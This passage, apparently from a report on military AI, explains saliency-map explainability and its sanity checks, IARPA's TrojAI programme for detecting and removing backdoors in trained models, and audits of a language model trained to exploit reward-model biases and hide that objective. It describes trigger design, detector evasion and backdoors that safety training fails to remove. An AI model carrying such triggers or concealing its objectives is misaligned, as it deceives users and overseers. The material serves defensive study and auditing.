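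Gunning and Aha saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, but they label their graph of it "notional", so it illustrates an expectation, not a measurement. Rudin's argument is strongest for systems such as a target score computed from a list of facts about a person. It is weaker for drone video, where a single pixel means nothing and a short rule over pixels would be useless. Other objections do not concern accuracy. An enemy who learns a short rule can evade it more easily, and a rule that everyone can read may still be a bad one. For example, an officer may be able to see that a checklist gives points for moving house, but that does not make moving house better evidence.

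In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018), Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations by source. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from something that observed the decision from outside. They accept rationalisations for making a user comfortable with a service robot, but want introspective explanations for accident investigation and legal compliance. They also warn that users may be unable to tell the two apart.

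### A vehicle classifier that relies on the ground

Suppose a developer trains an image model to tell tanks from lorries. Almost all the photographs of tanks come from a desert exercise, and almost all the lorries are on tarmac. A real network would have millions of weights, but suppose this one's behaviour depends on only two quantities. T is 1 if the vehicle has tracks and a turret, and G is 1 if the ground is sand. The score is T + 3G, and the model classifies the vehicle as a tank if the score exceeds 2.

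| Vehicle | Ground | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Sand | 4 | tank |
| Tank | Tarmac | 1 | lorry |
| Lorry | Sand | 3 | tank |
| Lorry | Tarmac | 0 | lorry |

The model is right only when the vehicle stands on its usual ground. If 95 per cent of the test images show vehicles on their usual ground, the model scores 95 per cent. In a town where half of the vehicles are tanks and the ground is unrelated to the type of vehicle, it scores 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

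A faithful explanation would reveal the problem before anyone used the model there. The gradient is 1 for the vehicle and 3 for the ground, so a saliency map of a tank in the desert would be brightest on the sand. A surrogate model would lead to the same conclusion, because hiding the sand lowers the score from 4 to 1 and changes the output to "lorry", while hiding the tank lowers it only to 3 and the model still reports a tank. The developer could then add pictures of tanks on tarmac and lorries on sand, and retrain the model.

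Real saliency maps are harder to read. If the brightest patch is where a tank's tracks meet the sand, a viewer cannot tell whether the network responds to the tracks or the sand. Sheh and Monteath class saliency maps among explanations that identify which attributes a model used but not how it used them. To find that out, a person has to test the model on altered pictures, such as one with the same tank pasted onto a road.

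### Tests of whether the maps are faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the model's computation. Users cannot judge this by eye. Someone who expects a tank detector to respond to turrets will probably be convinced by a map that outlines the turret, even if the detector's score depended on the sand. A method that traced the sharpest edges in every picture would produce many such maps.

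Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to check popular methods for this defect. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change a great deal. They used several networks, including a large one trained on everyday photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures.

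| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Map after the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradient at a late layer, which gives coarse regions | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values on the way back through the network | Stayed the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two together | Stayed the same |
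| Integrated gradients | Sums gradients along a path and multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline | Still looked similar, but positive and negative values were scrambled |

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still produced plausible maps for it, with most of the digit highlighted. They also showed that an edge detector, which involves no training or model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a related problem, because the multiplication copies the shapes in the image into the map.

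These results are good evidence against judging explanations by how they look, but weaker evidence against any particular method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Its experiments used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Artificial tasks like these also have the advantage that the tester knows what a correct map should highlight. A military tester could train a copy of the tank classifier on images where only the ground determines the label, then check whether the maps highlight the ground.

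Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it depends on them in the right way. The plain gradient passes, even though it gave a blank map for the toy network's worst error. The tests have nevertheless become a standard minimum. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to software that locates objects within a scene, a task closer to military target recognition. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed considerably when the weights were randomised.

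### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to an operator unless it leads to better decisions. DARPA's programme studied this in user experiments with 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's briefing for the agency near the programme's end. Of these participants, 10,800 worked without supervision, for example on an online platform. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and they helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also worsen performance. Trust rose significantly more when users could give the system advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car, than when they received explanations alone.

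The briefing states these conclusions without effect sizes, so they are hard to weigh. In one case it describes, radiologists saw example images that explained how a model detected a collapsed lung. They could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This shows why the programme needed to measure users' understanding of a model separately from the accuracy of their diagnoses.

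Alufaisan and colleagues, some of whom worked at the US Army's research laboratory, published more detailed results and found less benefit. They recruited 300 people online and asked each to make 50 judgements about either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor rule explaining it. On the income task, people who saw predictions were more accurate than those who worked alone, but adding explanations made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither predictions nor explanations improved accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve their ability to tell the difference, which conflicts with DARPA's finding that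 explanations help most when the AI errs. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI itself. On the reoffending task, 10 of 50 people outperformed the AI with predictions alone and 3 of 50 did so with explanations, but these numbers are too small to show that the explanations did harm.

The participants were not experts, the decisions were simple, and the experiment was too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect, so explanations might help trained analysts in ways this study would have missed. Later work with civilians has not settled whether explanations help. Haag, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, carried out a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants because some earlier studies had reported improvements and others no effect or a negative one. The type of explanation seems to matter.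 Cau (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests with different kinds of AI assistance. Explanations that listed the important features did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the verdict, improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand.

The evidence that explanations can raise trust is stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust in an AI with explanations at 8.8, compared with 7.3 for one without and 8.4 for their own unaided work. One participant relied on the explanations but performed poorly, a sign of misplaced trust. In a study of 573 participants, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado found that simple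 explanations with less information had stronger effects than detailed ones. This gives a supplier that wants users to feel confident a reason to omit information from explanations.

Experiments with military participants are rare, and a recent one tested advice without explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the civilians in 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates of 14 and 23 per cent.) The cadets responded almost identically to AI and human advice. They changed their answers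 in 8.5 per cent of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. These descriptions made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and suggest that their training may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The civilians also did the experiment three years earlier. The cadets' response to the testing record is encouraging, but the researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets believed a statement about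 testing that they could not check, and a supplier's exaggerated test report might have influenced them too.

These experiments suggest that adding an explanation to the screen of a system like Lavender would not by itself have made 20-second approvals safer. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the designs that best reduce automation bias make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust.

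### Explanations under changed conditions

Most of these experiments used a fixed task and a fixed kind of data, which armies seldom have. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025), a commentary written at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argues that the explainability of object detectors depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and the setting in which people use it. Explainability often degrades, it says, when the data change or when developers adapt a model to a new setting. The commentary gives no measurements, but the tank example shows how this could happen. In snow, neither sand nor tarmac is visible, so the network's score depends on how its weights happen to respond to white ground. A map may still highlight the turret, and an operator who learned to read such maps in the desert may draw the wrong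 conclusion. Explanations, like error rates, therefore need testing again after a change of theatre, season or sensor.

DARPA's programme is now mostly of historical interest. On the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a library of software that developers could adapt for defence or commercial products, and the XAITK site still presents the toolkit. Saliency maps and surrogates are still used for image classifiers and for models that score tabular data, but they are much less informative about large language models. For each word fragment a language model outputs, a gradient map gives one number per fragment of the input, which reveals little about why a long plan recommends one course of action over another. Researchers now concentrate on features and circuits in these models' activations, and auditors have tried such methods on a model with a hidden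 objective. These methods produce results for specialists, whereas DARPA wanted explanations that an analyst or vehicle operator could use.

When the programme ended, DARPA was already turning to the question of how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as those where every option does harm. The second half of Turek's briefing proposes presenting the same scenarios to an AI and to a reference group of human decision-makers, and measuring how closely their responses match. This comparison does not require an explanation of how the AI reached its decision.

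## IARPA's search for hidden backdoors in trained models

An explanation on an operator's screen covers only the input the model has just processed, so it does not reveal behaviour that appears only on untried inputs. A *backdoor*, or Trojan, is behaviour of this kind that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular *trigger*, in which case it produces the output the attacker chose. In an early academic demonstration, a network that recognised traffic signs misread a stop sign whenever a simple visual mark was present. A military equivalent would be an image model that finds tanks reliably unless they carry a certain painted pattern.

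IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in trained models. It began in 2020, and its last test rounds date from late 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the fullest public account of a government inspecting neural models after training. The programme's testers trained 19,264 models for the purpose, rather than using any from weapons. They put backdoors in about half, so they always knew which models had one.

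Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in use outside research, and scans of public model repositories with the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The scans are only partly reassuring, because they could find only the kinds of backdoor that the detectors recognise.

### Inspecting a model without its data

IARPA's stated goal for TrojAI is software that detects Trojans, or hidden backdoors, in AI systems before anyone deploys them. One way to look for a backdoor is to search the training data for tampered examples, but TrojAI mostly left this approach aside because buyers can seldom use it. An agency often gets its model from a contractor or a public repository, or adapts one that somebody else trained, so it has the weights but little or no access to the training data or process. Agencies that train their own models have a similar problem,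 since nobody can check every item in a dataset gathered from the internet.

The inspector needs the model's weights. Reese, the programme manager, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, that the researchers assumed they had access to the weights. TrojAI's inspectors could therefore examine all of the suspect model's internals, but they had no access to its training data. An agency that can only query a commercial model over a network could not use most of their methods. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture, but a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design, so the programme concentrated on the weights.

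### Why testing cannot rule out a trigger

The most obvious way to inspect a model is to run it on many inputs and look for wrong outputs. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) and the trigger is a sequence of five tokens. The number of possible triggers is

50,000⁵ = 3.125 × 10²³

A laboratory that tested a billion sequences per second would need about ten million years to try them all. After a billion random tests, the chance that one of them contained the trigger would be about 3 in 10¹⁵. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the testers know the trigger's length, that its position in the text does not matter, and that the testers would recognise the hidden behaviour.

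Tests on a random sample of ordinary inputs can still show roughly how often a model will fail in service. But an attacker knows the trigger and can use it when a failure would help him most.

A trigger also need not look like tampering. In one TrojAI environment, models drove a simulated wheeled vehicle towards a target while avoiding an obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or tailed the vehicle, a backdoored model drove at the obstacle instead. An enemy could set off such a trigger with its own vehicles, without touching the sensors. Researchers have also built language models with backdoors triggered by a topic of conversation, which leaves no fixed wording to search for.

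### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed summary statistics for each layer or part of a layer, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the median and the spread. It also treated each layer as a matrix, a table of numbers, and computed its *singular values*, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The team did the same for *reference models* that it knew to be clean or backdoored, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics. Given a suspect model's statistics, the classifier returns a probability that the model has a backdoor.

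The statistics mean little without reference models. If the largest weight in a layer is 4.1, an inspector cannot call that suspicious without knowing what is normal for clean models of the same design.

When the supplier has fine-tuned a public model, the inspector can also use the original as a reference, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's and studying only what changed. On one set of question-answering models, this step raised a detector's score from 0.90 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask which public model the supplier started from and to obtain an unmodified copy.

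Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of their units is arbitrary. Swapping the units *u* and *v* in the toy vehicle network, together with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's decisions. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them partly solves this. It raised the score on one set of digit-recognition models from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards the position of each weight, and it lowered the score for one group of image models with a common origin from 1.00 to 0.80.

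A team at the University of California San Diego found a trace of a backdoor that an inspector can look for within a single model. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a backdoor makes the model label every image with the trigger "lorry", the lorry row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. The inspector adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. Reference models still help, because the normal variation between rows depends on the model's design.

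Weight analysis can be very fast. ICSI's software needed about ten minutes for all the models in one malware-detection round. But the method works much less well on large models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few big ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor's changes to a layer must add up to 10, and that each weight normally differs by about 0.05 between clean models. In a layer with 100 weights, the backdoor shifts the average weight by 0.1, while independent normal differences shift it by only about 0.005 (0.05 divided by the square root of 100). The backdoor's effect is 20 times larger, so it is easy to see. In a layer with a million weights, the backdoor shifts the average by 0.00001, while normal differences shift it by about 0.00005. The backdoor's effect is then only a fifth of the normal variation, too small to detect from the average.

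Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter, and large models are the most expensive to train. The classifier gives the inspector only a probability, without a trigger that would demonstrate the backdoor, so a supplier accused of delivering a compromised model could reasonably ask for better evidence.

### Trigger inversion

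*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. The inspector picks one possible output, such as "lorry", and a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model give this output for a whole set of ordinary images. The weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the change step by step, guided by the same kind of gradient that produces a saliency map. A typical version looks for the change *d* that minimises

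average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *t*) over the images *x* + *λ* × size(*d*)

Here *f* is the model, *t* is the chosen output, and *L* is a penalty that is large when the model gives a different output. The last term penalises the size of *d*, which could be the number of pixels *d* alters, and *λ* sets how strongly the search prefers a small change. Without this term, the program could paint a lorry over every image, which would not show that the model has a backdoor.

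The program repeats the search for every possible output, and the inspector compares the sizes of the changes. In a clean model, it should take a large change to make the model label every image a lorry. A backdoor is a shortcut to one output, so the change that produces that output should be unusually small. Suppose the search on a model with ten classes finds changes of 12, 88, 90, 92, 93, 95, 97, 99, 101 and 104 pixels. The median is 94, and the median distance from it is 4.5. The 12-pixel change lies 82 below the median, about 18 times the median distance, while the others all lie within 2.3 times that distance. The inspector would then paste the 12-pixel pattern onto new images to check that it works.

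*Neural Cleanse*, an academic method that predates the programme, established this approach of searching class by class and comparing the results. TrojAI's teams refined it. SRI, an American research institute, replaced the simple outlier test with a classifier based on each candidate trigger's shape, colour and effect, although this again requires reference models. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by focusing more effort on classes where the search was making progress. In one test model, the backdoored class still required a larger change than many others in the first few rounds of the search, so an inspector who stopped then would probably have cleared the model.

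Object detectors make the search much larger, because the trigger might affect any object in the image and turn it into any other class. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, but some scanners took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team's scanner took a few hundred seconds, because it focused on the most promising pairs of classes and considered only compact polygonal patches. Considering only patches makes sense for cameras in the field, since an enemy can stick a patch on a vehicle but can hardly alter the whole scene.

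Text poses a different problem because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue team's software therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions in small steps and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word.

For large language models, the same team developed BAIT, which searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts as the first token of a response, and records how the model would continue. A clean model's continuation depends heavily on the prompt, whereas a model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it with high probability once given its first token, whatever the prompt is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only 50,000 starting points to try, instead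 of 3 × 10²³ triggers. BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights, and the team also tested it on three closed commercial models after fine-tuning them itself.

### How the programme tested its detectors

Separate teams built and tested the detectors. IARPA (2024) lists four lead contractors (Arm, ICSI, Peraton and SRI) and four testing partners, including the standards institute NIST. For each detection round, the testers built a new collection of models, published some with the answers and kept the rest on NIST's computers. Contractors submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on machines without a network connection, so researchers could not examine a difficult model by hand. In most rounds, NIST also held back a further set of models to check whether contractors had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

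A similar arrangement could in effect give inspectors white-box access to a supplier's secret weights, but both sides would still have to trust whoever ran the machines.

The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that analyse text, detect objects, play simple navigation games, and recognise malware and suspicious network traffic. The final additions were large language models with up to nine billion weights. The testers also supplied fewer reference models over time, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored example, because a real inspector may have very few.

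At first the testers scored detectors mainly by *cross-entropy*. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 if the detector gives 0.9 and 6.9 if it gives 0.999. Contractors learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme therefore switched to *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in seven rounds.

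| Round | Models in test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation games, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
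| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

The "related methods" include SRI's detector for the navigation games. It measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the model's choices, without reconstructing a trigger. Squares of lava ended the game, and a clean model reacted against them while a backdoored one did not.

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was better in every round. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful overall, especially as models grew. The object-detection rounds support this view. The models in the August 2022 round shared one dataset and had only two designs, so a classifier could learn what their weights normally looked like. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs, and the best score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the best score for trigger inversion fell only slightly.

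Even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half of the models had backdoors, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If an agency checks 1,000 models of which ten have backdoors, the detector will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 clean ones, so one alarm in twelve will be correct. An alarm should therefore lead to further investigation, not automatic rejection. One contractor's team suggested screening models with fast weight analysis and confirming the suspicious cases with trigger inversion.

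The perfect score on language models is limited evidence because the test set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. BAIT also averaged 0.98 across a set of 125 models, most of which the Purdue team had fine-tuned, while adapted versions of older methods averaged 0.61. But these backdoors produced fixed responses, which BAIT is designed to detect. If a backdoor made a planning model slightly favour one route, in different words each time, there would be no fixed sentence to find. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but also call large language models an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods obsolete against newer kinds of trigger.

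### Detectors on unfamiliar models

To test how well detectors transfer, NIST ran those from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the third round, for which the team had built it, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team improved with experience, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third.

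Moving a method to a different kind of data is harder. Contractors had to do substantial extra work before a method for images could handle text, because both the data and the structure of the models differ. SRI's detector for navigation games was one of the exceptions, scoring 0.99 in the game the team developed it for and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment.

An agency inspecting a radar classifier could not assume that a detector proven on photographs would work. It would probably need radar data to train its own clean and backdoored classifiers as reference models. TrojAI began from the assumption that agencies often lack the supplier's data. Inspecting a model's weights was supposed to avoid that problem, but part of it returns when detectors transfer poorly to new kinds of data.

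Attackers can also adapt. Researchers at Indiana University, who took part in the programme, built backdoors that evaded gradient-based trigger inversion but still worked. Detection scores from 2022 are therefore weak evidence of how well those detectors would work against an attacker who has studied them.

### Natural backdoors

A model can acquire a trigger without an attacker if it learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural Trojans. The tank classifier that relied on the type of ground had one, so anyone who discovered it could get a tank classified as a lorry by parking it on tarmac.

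Natural backdoors produced many false alarms because trigger inversion finds small changes that force an output, regardless of how the model came to respond to them. Poor training caused similar confusion, since a model that constantly mistakes lorries for tanks may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The testers made their models as accurate and robust as they could to reduce these problems, but contractors still had to filter out false alarms.

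The Purdue team's filter, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If a face-recognition model must distinguish Alex from Brian, who differ only in their noses, putting Brian's nose on Alex's picture will naturally change the output. A "trigger" that resembles Brian's nose is therefore not a sign of tampering, but one unrelated to the real differences between the two men is more suspicious. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of existing scanners by 2 to 41 per cent.

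An inspector should decide whether to ignore natural backdoors based on the purpose of the inspection. An intelligence service looking for sabotage can treat them as false alarms, but a commander needs to know about them because an enemy can exploit them even though nobody planted them. If a contract requires a search only for malicious backdoors, the supplier could filter these weaknesses out of its results.

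### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

Detecting a backdoor does not explain how it works. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried to find out with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used two question-answering models, one clean and one whose output changed when the text contained the word "playfully". They trained autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, for all 12 layers. Some features matched recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music.

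The researchers then looked for a feature that represented the backdoor. They took neutral words, such as years and city names, from texts with the trigger, texts without it, and texts with a harmless control word, "talkative". They then measured how many active features each pair of texts had in common. If the autoencoder had found the backdoor, the trigger should have reduced this overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and the control word should not have. In several layers the overlap was lower in the backdoored model, but this also happened when they compared harmless texts. They concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of a backdoor feature, though without the control word the lower overlap could easily have been mistaken for such evidence.

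*Linear probing* looks for one specified property instead of a whole dictionary of features. The probe is a simple classifier, like the one that detects a user's politics from a model's activations. The Carnegie Mellon researchers applied probes to 40 language models. For each layer, they collected activations from inputs that set off the backdoor and from inputs that did not, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

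*w* = mean(*h* with active backdoor) − mean(*h* without)

Here *h* is the list of activations at the end of the input. A new input's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in *w*. A high score suggests that the backdoor is active. Comparing how well the probes work in different layers can help locate the backdoor. The researchers also made harmless inputs that ended with the last word of the trigger, to prevent a probe from merely recognising that word.

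This design requires examples that contain the trigger, so an inspector would have to find the trigger before training the probe. Such probes can help people study a known backdoor or watch for its use, but not search for an unknown one. The same limitation applies to another TrojAI experiment, which used only five prompts per trigger and found that two backdoored language models attended more to their trigger words than a clean version did.

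### Removing a backdoor

An agency that finds a backdoor may not want to discard an expensive model, so in its later years TrojAI also ran rounds on repair. The testers measured both how much of the backdoor a repair removed and how much ordinary ability the model kept. They combined the two in a score called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀

*S* is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output, and *A* is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the repair. If a repair reduces attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 1 for a perfect repair.

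SRI achieved a fidelity above 0.9 on image classifiers, with attacks still succeeding about 7 per cent of the time. But its method left the backdoor in the weights and corrected the activations while the model was running, after comparing those for each input with those for 300 ordinary images. Deleting suspicious weights instead scored 0.52. A method from Peraton and Indiana University first retrains the model on randomly labelled images to erase both the backdoor and its ability to perform its task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

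Repairs of language models were much less successful. The testers measured these models' performance by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of accuracy. The best entry that Reese and colleagues report had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the organisers' own example submission. After its repairs, the attack still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 40 per cent, but its models then scored only 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The fidelity scores also somewhat overstate how well the repairs worked, because the testers gave clean models full marks for the attack half of the formula.

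Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They also cite experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. In some cases, training against the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

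TrojAI's testers could calculate fidelity only because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. An agency with a suspect model would have to use whatever trigger its own search had reconstructed, which may be incomplete or only one of several. The agency could measure exactly how much accuracy the model lost in the repair, but not how much of the backdoor remained.

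## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

TrojAI's detectors looked for a trigger that forces a particular output. A language model can also have a tendency that affects many outputs without any trigger. For example, a model that drafts supply plans might include long lists of contingencies because its training rewarded them, whether or not they help the mission. Researchers say a model has a *hidden objective* when it pursues an aim like this across many tasks and does not disclose it when asked. *Alignment auditing* is the search for such hidden or unintended behaviour.

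In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published a blind test of such audits, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, the only one that could do no more than query the model, failed. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, explained in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025) that the company wanted to prepare for the risk before models had dangerous hidden objectives in practice.

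### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores outputs. The language model learns to produce outputs that score well, including those that score well for bad reasons. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, which they called reward model biases. Two of these fictional biases were a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a preference for answers that recommend bottled water. The researchers trained their model on synthetic documents that described the biases as fact, and trained it to exploit them. They then added *adversarial training*, in which they tried to make the model reveal its objective and trained it not to.

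*Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a public copy of the model as a test case, points out that outside reviewers cannot recognise the biases from the outputs alone, because they are fictional. Someone who asks for a banana bread recipe and gets one with chocolate has no reason to be suspicious. The auditors had to find a pattern across unrelated topics and then work out what the topics had in common.

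### Four teams with different access

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had no training data and could only send queries, as an outside customer could. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get around the model's concealment, and searches of the training data.

The experiment is limited evidence that auditors need internal access, although it is often cited as proof. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the query-only team would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data. The training data included documents about the biases, so a team could have found important clues by searching the text, without examining activations. TrojAI assumed that a government buyer has the weights but not the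 training data, and none of the four teams was in this position.

Later researchers rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that others could try their methods on it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the altered model and the original Llama give to possible next tokens, and lists the tokens whose scores differ most. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was among the top tokens, which pointed to the common theme. This comparison does not require training data, but the auditor needs the original model, as TrojAI's inspectors did when they subtracted one set of weights from another. The biases it revealed also depended on which text the researchers ran through both models.

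### Linear probes

The linear probes that the Carnegie Mellon researchers used to study known backdoors can look for any other information for which an inspector has labelled examples. The score is again a weighted sum of activations, now with a constant *b* that sets the threshold:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the model, and the inspector fits the *w*s and *b* to labelled examples. A score above zero means the probe has detected the information.

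Suppose a model drafts orders, and an inspector wants to know whether it processes messages from exercises differently from messages about real operations. If it does, its behaviour in exercises may not reliably predict its behaviour in war. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the method.

| Message | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
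| Exercise | 5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Real operation | 1 | 2 | −4.5 |
| Real operation | 1 | 4 | −8.5 |

The average activations are (4, 1) for exercises and (1, 3) for real operations. Subtracting the second from the first gives *w* = (3, −2), and setting *b* to −3.5 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. The probe classifies all four messages correctly. A new exercise message with activations (4, 2) scores 12 − 4 − 3.5 = 4.5, which is positive, so the probe correctly classifies it as an exercise.

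Suppose every exercise message in the inspector's collection used the same printed form, and *h*₁ responds to the form. A real order on that form might have activations (4, 3). It would score 12 − 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, so the probe would wrongly label it an exercise. The inspector could only discover this by testing real orders on that form or exercise messages without it.

To test whether the model uses the information that a probe detects, the inspector has to intervene, as with *u* in the toy network, this time by removing the probe's direction from the activations:

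*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For the activations (4, 2), *w*·*h* is 8 and *w*·*w* is 13, so the new activations are about (2.15, 3.23). Their weighted sum, *w*·*h*′, is zero. If the drafted order stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the information the probe found, although it may hold that information in another form.

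Probes are cheap, but a probe for religious bias would not have revealed a preference for chocolate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that failed to isolate the "playfully" backdoor, does not need a chosen target. One half of it turns the activations *h* of the model under inspection into a list of feature values *f*, and the other half tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

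*f* = max(0, *Ah* + *a*)

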